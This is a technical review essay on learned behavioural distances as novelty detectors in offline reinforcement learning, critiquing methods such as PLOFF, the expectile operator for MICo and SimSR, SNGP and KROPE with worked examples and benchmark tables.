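But the reply concerns stability, not accuracy. A solution in which every distance is 0 is perfectly stable, yet it is the worst one for detecting novelty. A lower limit of zero also doesn't stop distances from growing too large. The paper's appendix mentions instabilities on the smaller datasets, which were recorded by human operators, when the distance used a discount factor above 0.9. The distance therefore uses 0.9, which differs from the agent's discount factor. This lower value shortens the horizon, so a reward difference 20 steps ahead has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.82 at γ = 0.99. Two actions whose consequences diverge only after a few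 seconds may then look alike even if the network learns its target perfectly.

### Noise and a gridworld

To check the learned distance, Dadashi and colleagues added random noise to the state or the action of recorded pairs and measured how far each noisy version was from the original. More noise produced larger distances. This rules out complete collapse near the data, but I think it shows little else, because almost any network that responds to its input would pass, probably including an untrained one. The test also doesn't compare the learned distances with correct ones, and noise in a detail that never affects rewards should not increase a behavioural distance at all. In a deterministic simulator, one could compute the correct distances from paired runs, as suggested earlier for MuJoCo, using the same random actions in both.

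A second check used a small gridworld with walls and a single rewarding square. The data came from 500 episodes of an agent that was learning the task and took a random action 10% of the time. The learned distances followed the layout of the walls. This is a better result than the noise test because each square had its own input and the inputs didn't show which squares were neighbours, so the network must have learned the layout from the transitions and rewards.

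However, squares far from the reward tended to get nearly the same vector, an example of the collapse that sparse rewards can cause. The authors describe this as a limitation when rewards are very sparse or the data cover little of the environment. The separate inputs would also cause trouble for a square the agent had never visited, because training would never have adjusted the weights attached to that square's input. Its position relative to the recorded squares would therefore depend partly on the random starting values of those weights.

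### What the benchmark scores can show

The main experiments used 24 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets: 12 for simulated walking and running robots and 12 for a simulated hand. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert one. The variants below include PLOFF with Euclidean distance between states and actions instead of the learned distance, and the same agent with no bonus. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a competing method that lowers the estimated values of actions not in the dataset.

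| Method | Locomotion | Hand manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| PLOFF | 48.0 | 45.0 |
| PLOFF with Euclidean distance | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| No bonus | 7.3 | −0.6 |
| CQL | 52.3 | 40.3 |

The agent learns almost nothing useful without the bonus, but whether the distance is learned matters much less. The learned distance beats the Euclidean one by 1.0 and 1.8 points, while the reported spread of the averages is 4 to 6 points. The lead on hand manipulation also comes from one dataset, in which an expert moves a ball to a target. PLOFF scores 107.0 on it and the Euclidean version scores 77.3. On the other 11 datasets, PLOFF averages 39.4 and the Euclidean version 40.0.

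Dadashi and colleagues were not surprised, because Euclidean distance already works well in some continuous control tasks. They expect Euclidean distance to fail on camera images, and a learned distance to be necessary there. That is plausible, but none of these tasks used images, so the experiments did not test the setting where a learned distance should help most.

Like the earlier benchmark results, these scores measure collected reward and are only indirect evidence about novelty detection. A distance can be wrong about many unfamiliar actions without lowering the score if the policy never chooses them. A low score may also be due to the value estimates or the data rather than the distance. For example, PLOFF did badly on most of the datasets from random policies and human operators, but so did every other method in the comparison. No actions were labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, so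 the experiments cannot measure how often the distance missed novelty.

### Whether a policy seeks out short distances

An agent that optimises against a learned score may exploit errors in that score. *LASER* (2026), a method for keeping a policy within the support of its data, starts from this problem in value estimates, which can be wrongly high for unfamiliar actions and so draw the policy towards them. In PLOFF, the policy maximises a quantity that rises when the value is overestimated or the distance is underestimated.

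Suppose a policy can choose among 100 unfamiliar actions, all at a true distance of 4 from the data, and each has an independent 5% chance of a learned distance of 0. In random checks of these actions, the learned distance would be wrong only 5% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 100 has a learned distance of 0 is 99.4%, and a policy that searches for the highest bonus is likely to find it. Accuracy on random test actions, such as the noisy ones above, can therefore overstate accuracy on the actions a policy chooses.

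The danger is smaller than this calculation suggests, because recorded actions also have a distance of 0. A wrongly short distance removes the penalty on an unfamiliar action, but the action still needs a higher estimated value than the recorded ones to be chosen. The worrying cases are those in which the distance and value estimates are both wrong. These may be fairly common, since both networks learn from the same records and could fail to capture the same detail.

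Dadashi and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, but their scores are mildly reassuring. The Euclidean distance between two different actions in the same state is never 0, so the Euclidean version leaves less room for this kind of error. If the policy had exploited the learned distance heavily, PLOFF would probably have scored worse than the Euclidean version, and on average it did not.

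### Other distances to a dataset

Several later methods still measure distance to the data but don't learn the distance from its own estimates. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, also train a network on random actions. For a recorded action a and a random action â in the same state, the target is the distance between a and â, which they can calculate exactly. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains closeness to data with a robot arm that moved forward 4 cm in one record and 5 cm in another from the same position. Trained on these records, this network would learn the average distance to the two recorded moves, which is 0.5 for a move of 4.5 cm and 5.5 for a move of 10 cm.

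This removes the circularity for new actions in recorded states. But the distance no longer depends on consequences, so a difference of half a centimetre counts the same whether or not it knocks over a glass. The network also still has to extrapolate in new states.

Other methods use a fixed distance. Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, find the nearest recorded state-action pair and pull the policy towards its action. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, subtracts a penalty from the reward based on the average distance to the ten nearest records. On data from a one-legged hopping robot, this raised the score from 80.1 to 98.9 and cut the spread between runs to about a quarter of its previous size, but it made little difference for two other robots. Wanjari computes the penalties in advance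 and only for recorded pairs, so they discourage actions that are rare in the data but are never applied to actions with no record.

Fixed distances can come with guarantees if the quantity of interest changes slowly enough. *Conditional Diffusion Model with OOD Mitigation as High-Dimensional Offline Resource Allocation Planner* (2025) penalises planned states by a smoothed distance to the data and bounds the model's error using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast that error can grow with distance. The bound's reliability depends on the constant, and the data alone cannot show how sharply the error rises outside them.

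Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stay closer to PLOFF. They learn a model that encodes a state and action and predicts the next state. The distance between two encoded pairs is the length of the shortest path between them, where a step is long if it greatly changes the prediction or the model's uncertainty. Paths that leave the data therefore tend to be long. The penalty is based on the distance to the five nearest records.

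Their results are stronger evidence for learning the distance than PLOFF's. The path distance beat the straight-line distance between the same encodings on eight of nine robot datasets, and clearly beat it on simulated driving. But the path starts wherever the encoder places the new pair, so if the encoder places it on top of a recorded pair, as encoder B did with state u, the path length and the penalty are both zero.

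Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add training examples outside the recorded data. Their model assigns each possible next state an energy, which should be low for real transitions and high for false ones. They argue that false examples made from pure noise are too easy to reject, so a model trained on them misses small departures from the data. They therefore also create false examples by slightly altering encodings of real next states. If the energy of a predicted next state is too high, they cut the simulated trajectory short. The altered examples give the network some training signal just outside the data, which PLOFF lacks, although an altered state may be a real one that nobody recorded.

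Recent work on temporal distance, the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, avoids PLOFF's dependence on rewards. *Temporal Distance-aware Transition Augmentation for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Kwon, 2025) learns such a distance from recordings without rewards, so it can separate squares far from a goal, which PLOFF would merge. The paper uses this distance to generate additional transitions, not to penalise distance from the dataset.

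*Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) ranks candidate action sequences by a learned temporal distance, but first rejects those that do not fit the recorded behaviour and those on which an ensemble of dynamics models disagrees. It argues that a low predicted cost is informative only for candidates that pass both checks. An agent that relied on PLOFF's distance could use similar checks, but they would be trained on the same records as the distance, so they would help only where they did not share its mistakes.

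## The expectile operator and what it repairs

Zang and colleagues address missing transitions by changing how training handles a pair of states with several different targets, without altering the recorded data or the targets themselves. Ordinary training moves the distance towards the average of the targets, whereas their version moves it towards an expectile, a generalised average that can give more weight to higher values. They argue that this keeps the distance from overfitting to incomplete data and implicitly avoids errors about states outside the data.

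### Computing an expectile

The mean of a set of numbers is the value m that minimises the average of (x − m)². The τ-expectile minimises the same average, but with each squared difference weighted by τ if x is above m and by 1 − τ if x is below it. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal, so the expectile is the mean.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition that *GEM* (2026), a method for choosing actions in offline reinforcement learning, also uses:

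τ · E[amount by which x exceeds m] = (1 − τ) · E[amount by which x falls short of m]

Suppose the targets 0 and 10 are equally likely. The expectile m then satisfies τ(10 − m) = (1 − τ)m, so m = 10τ. It is 5 at τ = 0.5, 6 at τ = 0.6 and 9 at τ = 0.9.

The result also depends on how common each value is. If only one target in ten is 10 and the rest are 0, the mean is 1 and the expectile is 1.43 at τ = 0.6 and 5 at τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the largest value that can occur, however rare it is.

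### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, used expectiles to deal with unseen actions. In standard Q-learning, the target for a recorded transition is the reward plus γ times the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. The dataset has no record of most of those actions in that state, and taking the maximum tends to pick one whose value the network overestimates.

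Implicit Q-learning never evaluates those actions. It trains two functions in alternation:

1. V(s) learns an upper expectile of Q(s,a) over the actions recorded in s.
2. Q(s,a) learns the average of r + γV(s') by ordinary squared error.

The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q is high relative to V. If half of a state's recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 10, V is 9 at τ = 0.9, close to the value of the best recorded action. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the best value obtainable with actions the behaviour policy could take.

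Two functions are necessary because taking an expectile of r + γV(s') directly would overvalue actions that sometimes have lucky outcomes. An action that leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability is worth 5 on average, but its 0.9-expectile is 9. If one function first averages over chance outcomes, the expectile reflects only differences between actions.

Implicit Q-learning did best on six datasets in which a simulated robot has to cross a maze. Few or none of the recorded runs are near-optimal, so the agent has to join parts of different runs. Implicit Q-learning scored 378.0 in total, against 303.6 for conservative Q-learning and 125.3 for a method that improves on the behaviour policy only once. On nine datasets of walking and running robots, it roughly tied with conservative Q-learning, scoring 692.4 against 698.5.

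Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for walking and running. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still gives 0.7 as the typical setting. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ cut implicit Q-learning's total return by 16.2%.

Since continuous states almost never recur exactly, the method relies on the network treating similar states alike, as Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge.

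### The expectile loss for distances

Zang and colleagues apply the idea to pairs of states. In the version without a dynamics model, the target for a recorded pair still combines the reward difference with the distance between the recorded next states, and only the loss changes. If δ is the target minus the current distance, training adjusts the encoder to reduce τδ² when δ is positive and (1 − τ)δ² when it is negative.

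With τ = 0.6, a distance that is too short costs 1.5 times as much as one that is too long by the same amount. With τ = 0.7, it costs 2.3 times as much. (The paper's main text prints the resulting update with a minus sign, which would push the distance away from its target, but the proofs have the correct plus sign.)

An upper expectile is optimistic for values but cautious for a distance that judges novelty, because it tends to treat states as different. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024) uses a τ below 0.5 for values, which lowers the estimates.

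At τ = 0.5 the operator matches MICo's except that it averages the reward differences over pairs of actions. Zhang and colleagues later proposed this averaging in their 2025 revision.

### Contraction, monotonicity and the limit

Zang and colleagues first prove that the update still converges. If α is the step size, one update of every pair multiplies the largest remaining error by at most

1 − 2α(1 − γ) · min{τ, 1 − τ}

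With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5, this factor is 0.995 at τ = 0.5, 0.996 at τ = 0.6 and 0.999 at τ = 0.9. Halving the error then takes at most about 138, 173 and 693 updates, respectively. The lemma also allows τ = 0, but the factor there is exactly 1, so the lemma guarantees no progress.

They also prove that raising τ never lowers a distance at the fixed point. The effect can build up over many steps. Suppose state z repeats forever with reward 0, and a trap state repeats forever with reward −1. With γ = 0.9, the distance between them is 10. A chain of ten junctions leads to the trap, and at each junction the dataset contains two actions equally often, both with reward 0. One action leads to z and the other leads one step closer to the trap.

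For a junction and z, one target is 0 and the other is 0.9 times the distance from z to the next state on the path, so the expectile is 0.9τ times that distance. The junction furthest from the trap is therefore at distance 10 · (0.9τ)^10 from z.

| τ | Expectile of 0 and 10 | Distance from z to the furthest junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.22 |
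| Limit, τ → 1 | 10 | 3.49 |

The behaviour policy goes from the furthest junction to the trap only once in 1,024 attempts, so the trap barely affects the ordinary average. In the limit of the expectile operator, all that matters is whether the records contain a route to the trap. This would help an agent that has to recognise a dangerous state before anything goes wrong.

The main theorem concerns this limit and assumes a deterministic environment with a fixed, finite dataset. As τ approaches 1, the distance between x and y approaches the largest value of G* over the actions available in each state, where

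G*((x,a),(y,b)) = |r(x,a) − r(y,b)| + γ · max over a', b' of G*((x',a'),(y',b'))

Formally, the maximum covers every action the behaviour policy could take. Zang and colleagues treat these as the actions in the dataset, although a finite dataset may lack some of them.

The assumption of a deterministic environment matters in practice because the paper's pseudocode applies the expectile to individual targets, without the separate function that implicit Q-learning uses to average out chance. If transitions are random, a high τ therefore inflates the distance between two states whenever their sampled outcomes differ by chance.

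The limit also differs from the original bisimulation metric, which compares the same action in both states. G* compares two actions chosen independently, so a state can be far from itself. In the looping system with K = 1, suppose the dataset contains both actions equally often in both states. The reward difference is then 0 or 1 with equal probability for any pair of states, even a state paired with itself. The fixed point satisfies G = τ + 0.9G, so every distance is 10τ. As τ approaches 1, an exact copy of a recorded state would get the highest possible novelty score. A SimSR encoder would avoid this because its self-distances are always 0.

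### Why the missing-transition failure remains

Zang and colleagues say that setting τ = 1 makes learning fully in-sample, and that adjusting τ avoids the failure in Proposition 4 "in an implicit manner". They don't prove the second claim, and a short calculation that is not in their paper counts against it.

Suppose a recorded pair has one target y and the current distance is g. The expectile loss is τ(y − g)² if g is shorter than y and (1 − τ)(y − g)² if it is longer. For any τ strictly between 0 and 1, both weights are positive, so the loss is zero only when g = y. Likewise, the loss over a whole dataset is zero only if every distance matches all of its targets.

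The wrong solutions from earlier therefore still have zero loss at every τ. These include Zang and colleagues' example, with distances of C between the recorded states and C/γ between their successors, and the encoder that maps all four states to 0 when the transitions out of t1 and t2 are missing.

Setting τ to exactly 1 makes the problem worse, because any distance at or above its target then has zero loss. The limit theorem describes what happens as τ approaches 1, and the convergence proof excludes τ = 1 itself.

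The limit theorem doesn't cover the missing transitions either. No action is recorded in t1 or t2, so the maximum over recorded actions there is taken over an empty set. A strictly in-sample method would have to discard any target that depends on such states. The pseudocode doesn't do this, and encodes every recorded next state whether or not the dataset contains a transition out of it. Discarding the target would remove a possible source of error but leave the distance between s1 and s2 without a target.

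No other operator could solve this, because the same two records fit both the four-state environment and one where every reward is 0. An expectile can favour longer distances, which helps in one of these environments and hurts in the other.

The comparison with implicit Q-learning is also flawed. Standard Q-learning evaluates unseen actions, so replacing its maximum with an expectile removes a source of error. The ordinary targets of MICo and basic SimSR use only recorded rewards and next states, so they had no unseen actions to remove. Their weakness is that some next states have no recorded continuation, and the expectile targets use the same states. PLOFF might gain more from in-sample targets because it evaluates random actions during training.

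### Recorded pairs and unseen states

Keeping unseen actions out of the targets, regularising the distances between recorded states, and correcting the distances to unseen states are three separate aims. MICo and basic SimSR already keep unseen actions out of the targets without an expectile.

The expectile affects recorded pairs when their targets conflict, either because a state has several recorded actions or because the encoder cannot distinguish two pairs of states and so gives them the same distance. With targets of 0 and 10, the learned distance at τ = 0.6 is 6 rather than the mean, 5. The heavier penalty on distances below their targets may counteract collapse, which could explain why the operator improves performance, but Zang and colleagues didn't test this.

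At the values of τ that work in practice, the shift is often too small to change a decision. Suppose the encoder cannot separate a group of pairs, and one in ten has a target of 10 while the rest have 0. The learned distance is 1 at τ = 0.5, 1.43 at τ = 0.6 and 2.06 at τ = 0.7. If the agent asks for help when the distance exceeds 2, it does so only at the last of these values. If only one pair in a hundred had a target of 10, τ would have to exceed 0.96 for the agent to ask for help.

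Solving the novelty problem requires correct distances to unseen states, and the expectile loss has no term for those. Encoders A and B, which give different distances for the unseen state u, both have zero loss at every τ. The loss may still help indirectly, because a network that learns to keep recorded states further apart might also keep new states further from them. But it favours separation only along features that distinguish recorded states with different targets. If u differs from s1 in a feature that doesn't distinguish such states, raising τ does not train the encoder to represent it.

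### Benchmark results

Zang and colleagues tested the expectile on the same 12 D4RL locomotion datasets as reward scaling, again with frozen encoders. They trained the policies with TD3+BC, an offline method that combines value estimates with imitation of the recorded actions. They set τ to 0.6 for SimSR and 0.7 for MICo, and used ten random seeds. The expectile improved the overall performance of both methods. With reward scaling alone, SimSR had only matched TD3+BC without a pretrained encoder. Adding the expectile raised its final performance and made it learn faster. This is the best evidence for the operator, because only the loss changed.

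They also used V-D4RL, a benchmark with camera images, and trained the policies with a version of TD3+BC that adds data augmentation. HOMER, which learns to distinguish consecutive images from random pairs, was the strongest of the four other ways to train the encoder. The scores below are average returns over three seeds.

| Dataset | MICo | MICo + expectile | SimSR | SimSR + scaling + expectile | HOMER |
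|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 177 | 449 | 391 | 491 | 475 |
| Walker, medium | 450 | 447 | 443 | 480 | 439 |
| Cheetah, medium-replay | 335 | 357 | 374 | 462 | 306 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 207 | 240 | 197 | 240 | 283 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 282 | 341 | 360 | 547 | 383 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 586 | 635 | 755 | 845 | 781 |
| Cheetah, expert | 308 | 331 | 409 | 454 | 218 |
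| Walker, expert | 370 | 447 | 578 | 580 | 686 |
| Reported total | 2,715 | 3,253 | 3,507 | 4,043 | 3,571 |

Two of the reported totals don't match their columns, which add up to 3,247 for MICo with the expectile and 4,099 for the full version of SimSR. The ranking is the same with the corrected totals.

The full version of SimSR had the highest total and the best score on five of the eight datasets. But it combines the expectile with reward scaling, so the improvement of more than 500 points cannot be credited to the expectile alone. MICo gives a better comparison because it doesn't use scaling. About half of its gain comes from one dataset, where its score rose from 177 to 449, and its total stayed below those of HOMER and the original SimSR.

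None of these experiments measured whether the distances became more accurate or whether they detected unfamiliar states. Zang and colleagues could have partly tested accuracy in their physics-simulator experiment, but they did not compare distances learned with and without the expectile there.

Higher returns are weak evidence of better distances. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five methods, including MICo and SimSR, across 370 task configurations with various kinds of distracting noise. They also measured how well each encoder filtered out the noise. SimSR did best when the inputs were physical states with random noise added, but Luo, Ni and colleagues attribute this largely to the loss that trains its dynamics model and to the fixed length of its vectors. Training the encoder with the distance loss alone improved noise filtering only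 marginally. Their agents learned online and without an expectile, so the study doesn't contradict the V-D4RL gains, but it does show that a method can earn high returns for reasons other than its distance loss.

### The narrow range of useful τ

Zang and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.3 to 0.7 on the same 12 D4RL datasets. Performance rose gradually up to 0.6 and fell sharply at 0.7. They suggest that a larger τ leads the network to overestimate and may make the value function explode.

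The convergence result does not predict such a fall, since the factor for γ = 0.99 rises only from 0.996 to 0.997. The junction example offers a possible explanation. Raising τ from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the expectile of a single pair of targets by a sixth, but it makes the distance over ten steps nearly five times as large. If some of the targets are too high, a larger τ could amplify the errors in a similar way.

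The sharp fall in performance so close to the best setting suggests that the results are sensitive to τ, although they describe it as robust because one value per method worked across all the D4RL datasets. They also accept that the best τ may depend on the dataset. They tested nothing above 0.7, so the theorem about τ approaching 1 describes a setting far from the one that worked.

An agent with only recorded data would also struggle to choose τ. Comparing returns requires running policies in the environment, and comparing novelty scores requires examples of unfamiliar states. Training losses can't be compared across values of τ either, because changing τ changes the loss function.

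### Later work on behavioural distances

Zang and colleagues presented the operator at NeurIPS 2023, and no independent replication seems to have appeared since. Later work has mostly changed other parts of the method, such as the adaptive weights in the 2025 revision. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* still gives the symmetric squared loss as the typical way to train an encoder.

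*Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (Pavse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that behavioural similarity can help offline. Its method, KROPE, estimates the value of a chosen target policy from data that other policies may have collected. KROPE learns a similarity score instead of a distance, and treats two state-action pairs as similar if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar pairs under the target policy. Pavse and colleagues prove that a standard iterative method for estimating values converges when it uses KROPE's representations. KROPE made value estimates more stable and accurate on 10 of 13 offline datasets. They measured the error in the estimated values, which tests the representation more directly than the return of a newly trained policy would.

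However, their theory assumes that every action the target policy might take has some chance of appearing in the dataset. This excludes actions for which an offline agent has no evidence, and KROPE does not use an expectile or any other device to replace them.

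## Constraints and independent tests for a learned distance

Encoders A and B fit the same records equally well for any value of τ in the loss. A remedy that favours encoder A has to add information that the behavioural loss lacks, such as the distance between the raw images, the content of the next image, or the true future of a state outside the dataset.

### Encoders that preserve distances

Smoothness puts only an upper limit on the distance between two vectors. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, add a lower limit. They require an encoder φ to satisfy

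L1 · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L2 · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, with 0 < L1 < 1 < L2. Mathematicians call this the bi-Lipschitz condition. With L1 above zero, an encoder cannot put an unseen state exactly on top of a recorded one unless their images are identical.

SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process) enforces the condition through the network's structure. It uses residual blocks, h(x) = x + g(x), which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it. If g multiplies any distance by at most α < 1, the correction can bring two inputs x and y closer by at most α · ‖x − y‖, so they leave the block at least (1 − α) · ‖x − y‖ apart.

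To keep g within this limit, SNGP estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, at every training step. If the norm exceeds a chosen threshold, SNGP scales the matrix's weights down.

The guarantee weakens quickly as blocks are stacked, because the factors multiply. With ten blocks, the limits are:

| α | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
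| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

With α = 0.5, two images 100 apart might end up only 0.1 apart. This is a worst case, and a real network may preserve distances much better.

Compression causes another problem. A residual block's output is as long as its input, but an encoder for camera images usually has to turn thousands of pixels into a short vector. No continuous function can do that and give every possible image a different vector. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, notes that real data usually lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. An encoder could preserve distances on that surface, but an unfamiliar image may lie off it.

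DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification), which van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a gradient penalty instead. The gradient measures how fast a network's output changes with its input, and the two-sided penalty discourages gradients that are too large or too small. Liu and colleagues argue that this penalty is poorly suited to residual networks because it can push g, the function a block adds to its input, towards zero, so that the block just copies its input.

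A gradient penalty is also less reliable for unseen states, because training computes it only at particular inputs, whereas limits on the weights apply everywhere. A gradient of the right size also doesn't prevent the network from merging different states. For example, a network that outputs the brightness of one pixel has a gradient of size 1 everywhere but ignores every other pixel.

### Evidence from image recognition

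SNGP combines the constrained encoder with a Gaussian process output layer. The layer's uncertainty rises as an input's vector moves away from the training vectors, so it works much like a novelty score.

Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers with each part alone and with both. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. Unlike the AUC, this measure's chance level depends on the proportion of new images. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

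| Method | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| DUQ | 0.973 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.732 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

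Each heading lists the training images first and the new images second. On the networks trained on CIFAR-100, neither part helped much alone, but the two together did. Distances between vectors are a better guide to novelty when something has stopped the encoder from merging inputs. This may partly explain why feature distances did so badly in Dietterich and Guyer's experiments, where nothing prevented merging.

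A test on two-dimensional data gave the same result. With the Gaussian process but no constraint, the network's uncertainty still depended strongly on the boundary between the two categories. Liu and colleagues suggest that an unconstrained encoder can discard any information not needed for its predictions. A behavioural encoder can likewise discard anything that doesn't help it match its targets.

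### The conflict with bisimulation

In a bisimulation metric, two views x and y that differ only in their clouds are at distance 0, but the lower limit requires a distance of at least L1 · ‖x − y‖. A learned distance that obeys this limit therefore cannot be correct for any L1 above zero, even with complete data.

Suppose changing the clouds moves an image by 50 in pixel distance, while turning a green light red moves it by 3. The agent asks for help when the learned distance exceeds 2. The lower limit requires the learned distance to be at least L1 times the pixel distance. If the agent is not to ask for help when only the clouds change, L1 · 50 must be at most 2, so L1 can be at most 0.04. The limit then guarantees a learned distance of only 0.12 for the red light, far below the threshold. To guarantee that the agent asks for help at the red light, L1 would have to exceed 2/3. The images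 with different clouds would then be more than 33 apart, so the agent would ask for help with those too.

The constraint can guarantee an alarm for the red light and none for the clouds only if the light changes the image more than the clouds do. In that case, a suitable threshold on pixel distance would also separate them, so the guarantee adds nothing. Training may still push the red light further away than the guarantee requires.

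A small L1 does little harm. If the images of s1 and t1 are 1 apart and L1 is 0.1, the encoder must separate two states that should coincide, but only by 0.1 on a scale that runs to 10. This L1 also rules out the exact overlap between u and s1 in encoder B. But if the images of u and s1 are also 1 apart, the encoder could still place u only 0.1 from s1, and the agent would carry on without asking.

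Liu and colleagues expect the condition to preserve meaningful differences, because the upper limit keeps small, meaningless pixel changes from causing large changes in the network's output. The limit doesn't help with clouds, which change many pixels. It might help to measure the input distance between features from an encoder pretrained on other images, if those features change little with the weather. The extra information would come from the pretraining data.

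Another option is to keep two encoders. The policy could use the behavioural one, which ignores clouds, while the alarm uses one that preserves distances. This avoids the conflict during training, but the alarm would again react to clouds.

### A kernel that stabilises value estimates

The similarity score in KROPE, the value-estimation method of Pavse and colleagues, is a kernel. For two state-action pairs x and y, it is

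k(x,y) = 1 − |r(x) − r(y)| / (r_max − r_min) + γ · E[k(x',y')]

Here x' and y' are the next state-action pairs under the target policy. The encoder is trained to produce vectors whose dot product equals k. The corresponding distance is k(x,x) + k(y,y) − 2k(x,y), the squared straight-line distance between the vectors.

In the four-state example, t1 and t2 each have a similarity of 10 to themselves and 0 to each other, so their distance is 20. States s1 and s2 have a similarity of 1 to each other, which gives a distance of 18. These distances are twice the earlier ones of 10 and 9. In a deterministic system, the kernel therefore contains the same information as the distances already described, apart from scale.

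KROPE's advantage appears when the agent uses the vectors to estimate values. Each estimate is a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates. Each round refits the weights to the reward plus γ times the previous estimate for the next pair.

This can fail even with a single coordinate. Suppose the dataset contains one transition with reward 0, from a pair with coordinate 1 to a pair with coordinate 2, and the current weight is w. The estimate for the next pair is 2w, so with γ = 0.9 the new weight is 0.9 · 2w = 1.8w. After ten rounds, the weight is about 357 times its starting value.

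KROPE rules out these coordinates. For coordinates f and f' of the same sign, the kernel requires f² = 1 + 0.9 · f'², so f' is always less than 1.054 times f. Each round then multiplies the weight by less than 0.9 · 1.054, or about 0.95, so the estimate converges. Pavse and colleagues prove more generally that, for vectors with many coordinates, every eigenvalue of the matrix that updates the weights has an absolute value below 1.

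Merging state-action pairs at KROPE distance 0 provably gives a Bellman-complete representation, which means that applying the Bellman update to any value function the representation can express gives another one it can express. The proof assumes that each merged group has a different reward. This is a strong assumption in sparse-reward tasks, where many groups with different futures all give a reward of 0.

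The theorem assumes that the dataset can contain every action of the target policy in every state of the environment, so it does not cover state u, which the behaviour policy never reaches. Stability also does not show whether the encoder puts u in the right place, because it is a property of the value estimates built on the vectors.

Learning the vectors can diverge because the targets contain the encoder's own estimates. KROPE diverged on three of the 13 datasets, although every competing method also diverged on two of those three. In a small artificial example, Pavse and colleagues found that KROPE diverged when both transitions in a pair were of a troublesome kind, but not when one was harmless. If a tenth of transitions are troublesome, only 1% of random pairs consist of two troublesome transitions.

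### Distances that grow with uncertainty

The shortest-path distance of Tennenholtz and Mannor adds information about the next state, which a decoder network predicts from the encoded state and action, z. The prediction has a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z). If z and the next state each have one dimension, a small step dz has length

√( μ'(z)² + σ'(z)² ) · dz

where μ' and σ' are the rates at which the mean and the standard deviation change. If the mean changes steadily by 3 along a path and the standard deviation by 4, the path has length 5, compared with 3 if the uncertainty had stayed constant.

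So the extra length comes from changes in uncertainty rather than from high uncertainty itself. If the standard deviation rises at the edge of the data and then levels off, this term adds no length further out. A state beyond the edge is still a long distance from the data, because any path back has to cross the edge. But the decoder learns its standard deviation from the records, and the loss doesn't require that standard deviation to rise outside them.

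Tennenholtz and Mannor capture uncertainty due to missing data by training several decoders on resampled data and averaging their squared rates of change. Suppose two decoders have constant standard deviations, and their means change at rates of 3 and −3. Their average prediction stays the same along the path, but the average squared rate is 9, so each unit of path has length 3. Disagreement about the direction of change therefore increases the distance.

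They illustrated the metric in a four-room gridworld, using 10,000 random moves. The path distances followed the route an agent would have to walk, while straight-line distances between the same vectors separated the rooms less well.

Their agent scored higher than MOPO, whose penalty comes from an ensemble of dynamics models, on seven of nine robot datasets. One exception was a hopping robot with mixed expert data, where it scored 574 and MOPO scored 1,063. The path distance also took about five times as long to compute as a penalty based on the decoder's variance.

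Training an encoder to predict the next state can preserve details that the rewards don't reflect. If the records show cars stopping at red lights and moving at green ones, the colour of the light helps predict what the cars will do, so training encourages the encoder to keep it even if every recorded reward is the same. But training it to predict the next image also encourages it to keep details that don't matter to driving, such as the clouds.

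### Ensembles and raw-input alarms

An ensemble of behavioural distances adds no information about the unseen state and helps only if its members disagree. Each member should therefore compute its targets from its own encoder, because a shared target would push them all towards the same estimate. The members can represent the same state with different vectors, since the agent compares only the distances each member computes between its own vectors.

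Suppose each of five encoders has an independent 30% chance of placing u too close to a recorded state. An agent that asks for help whenever the highest of the five scores exceeds the threshold would miss u only if all five encoders made this error, which has a probability of 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. But if there is a 20% chance that the records lack the information any encoder would need to learn the relevant feature, the chance of a miss stays near 20% no matter how many encoders the agent adds.

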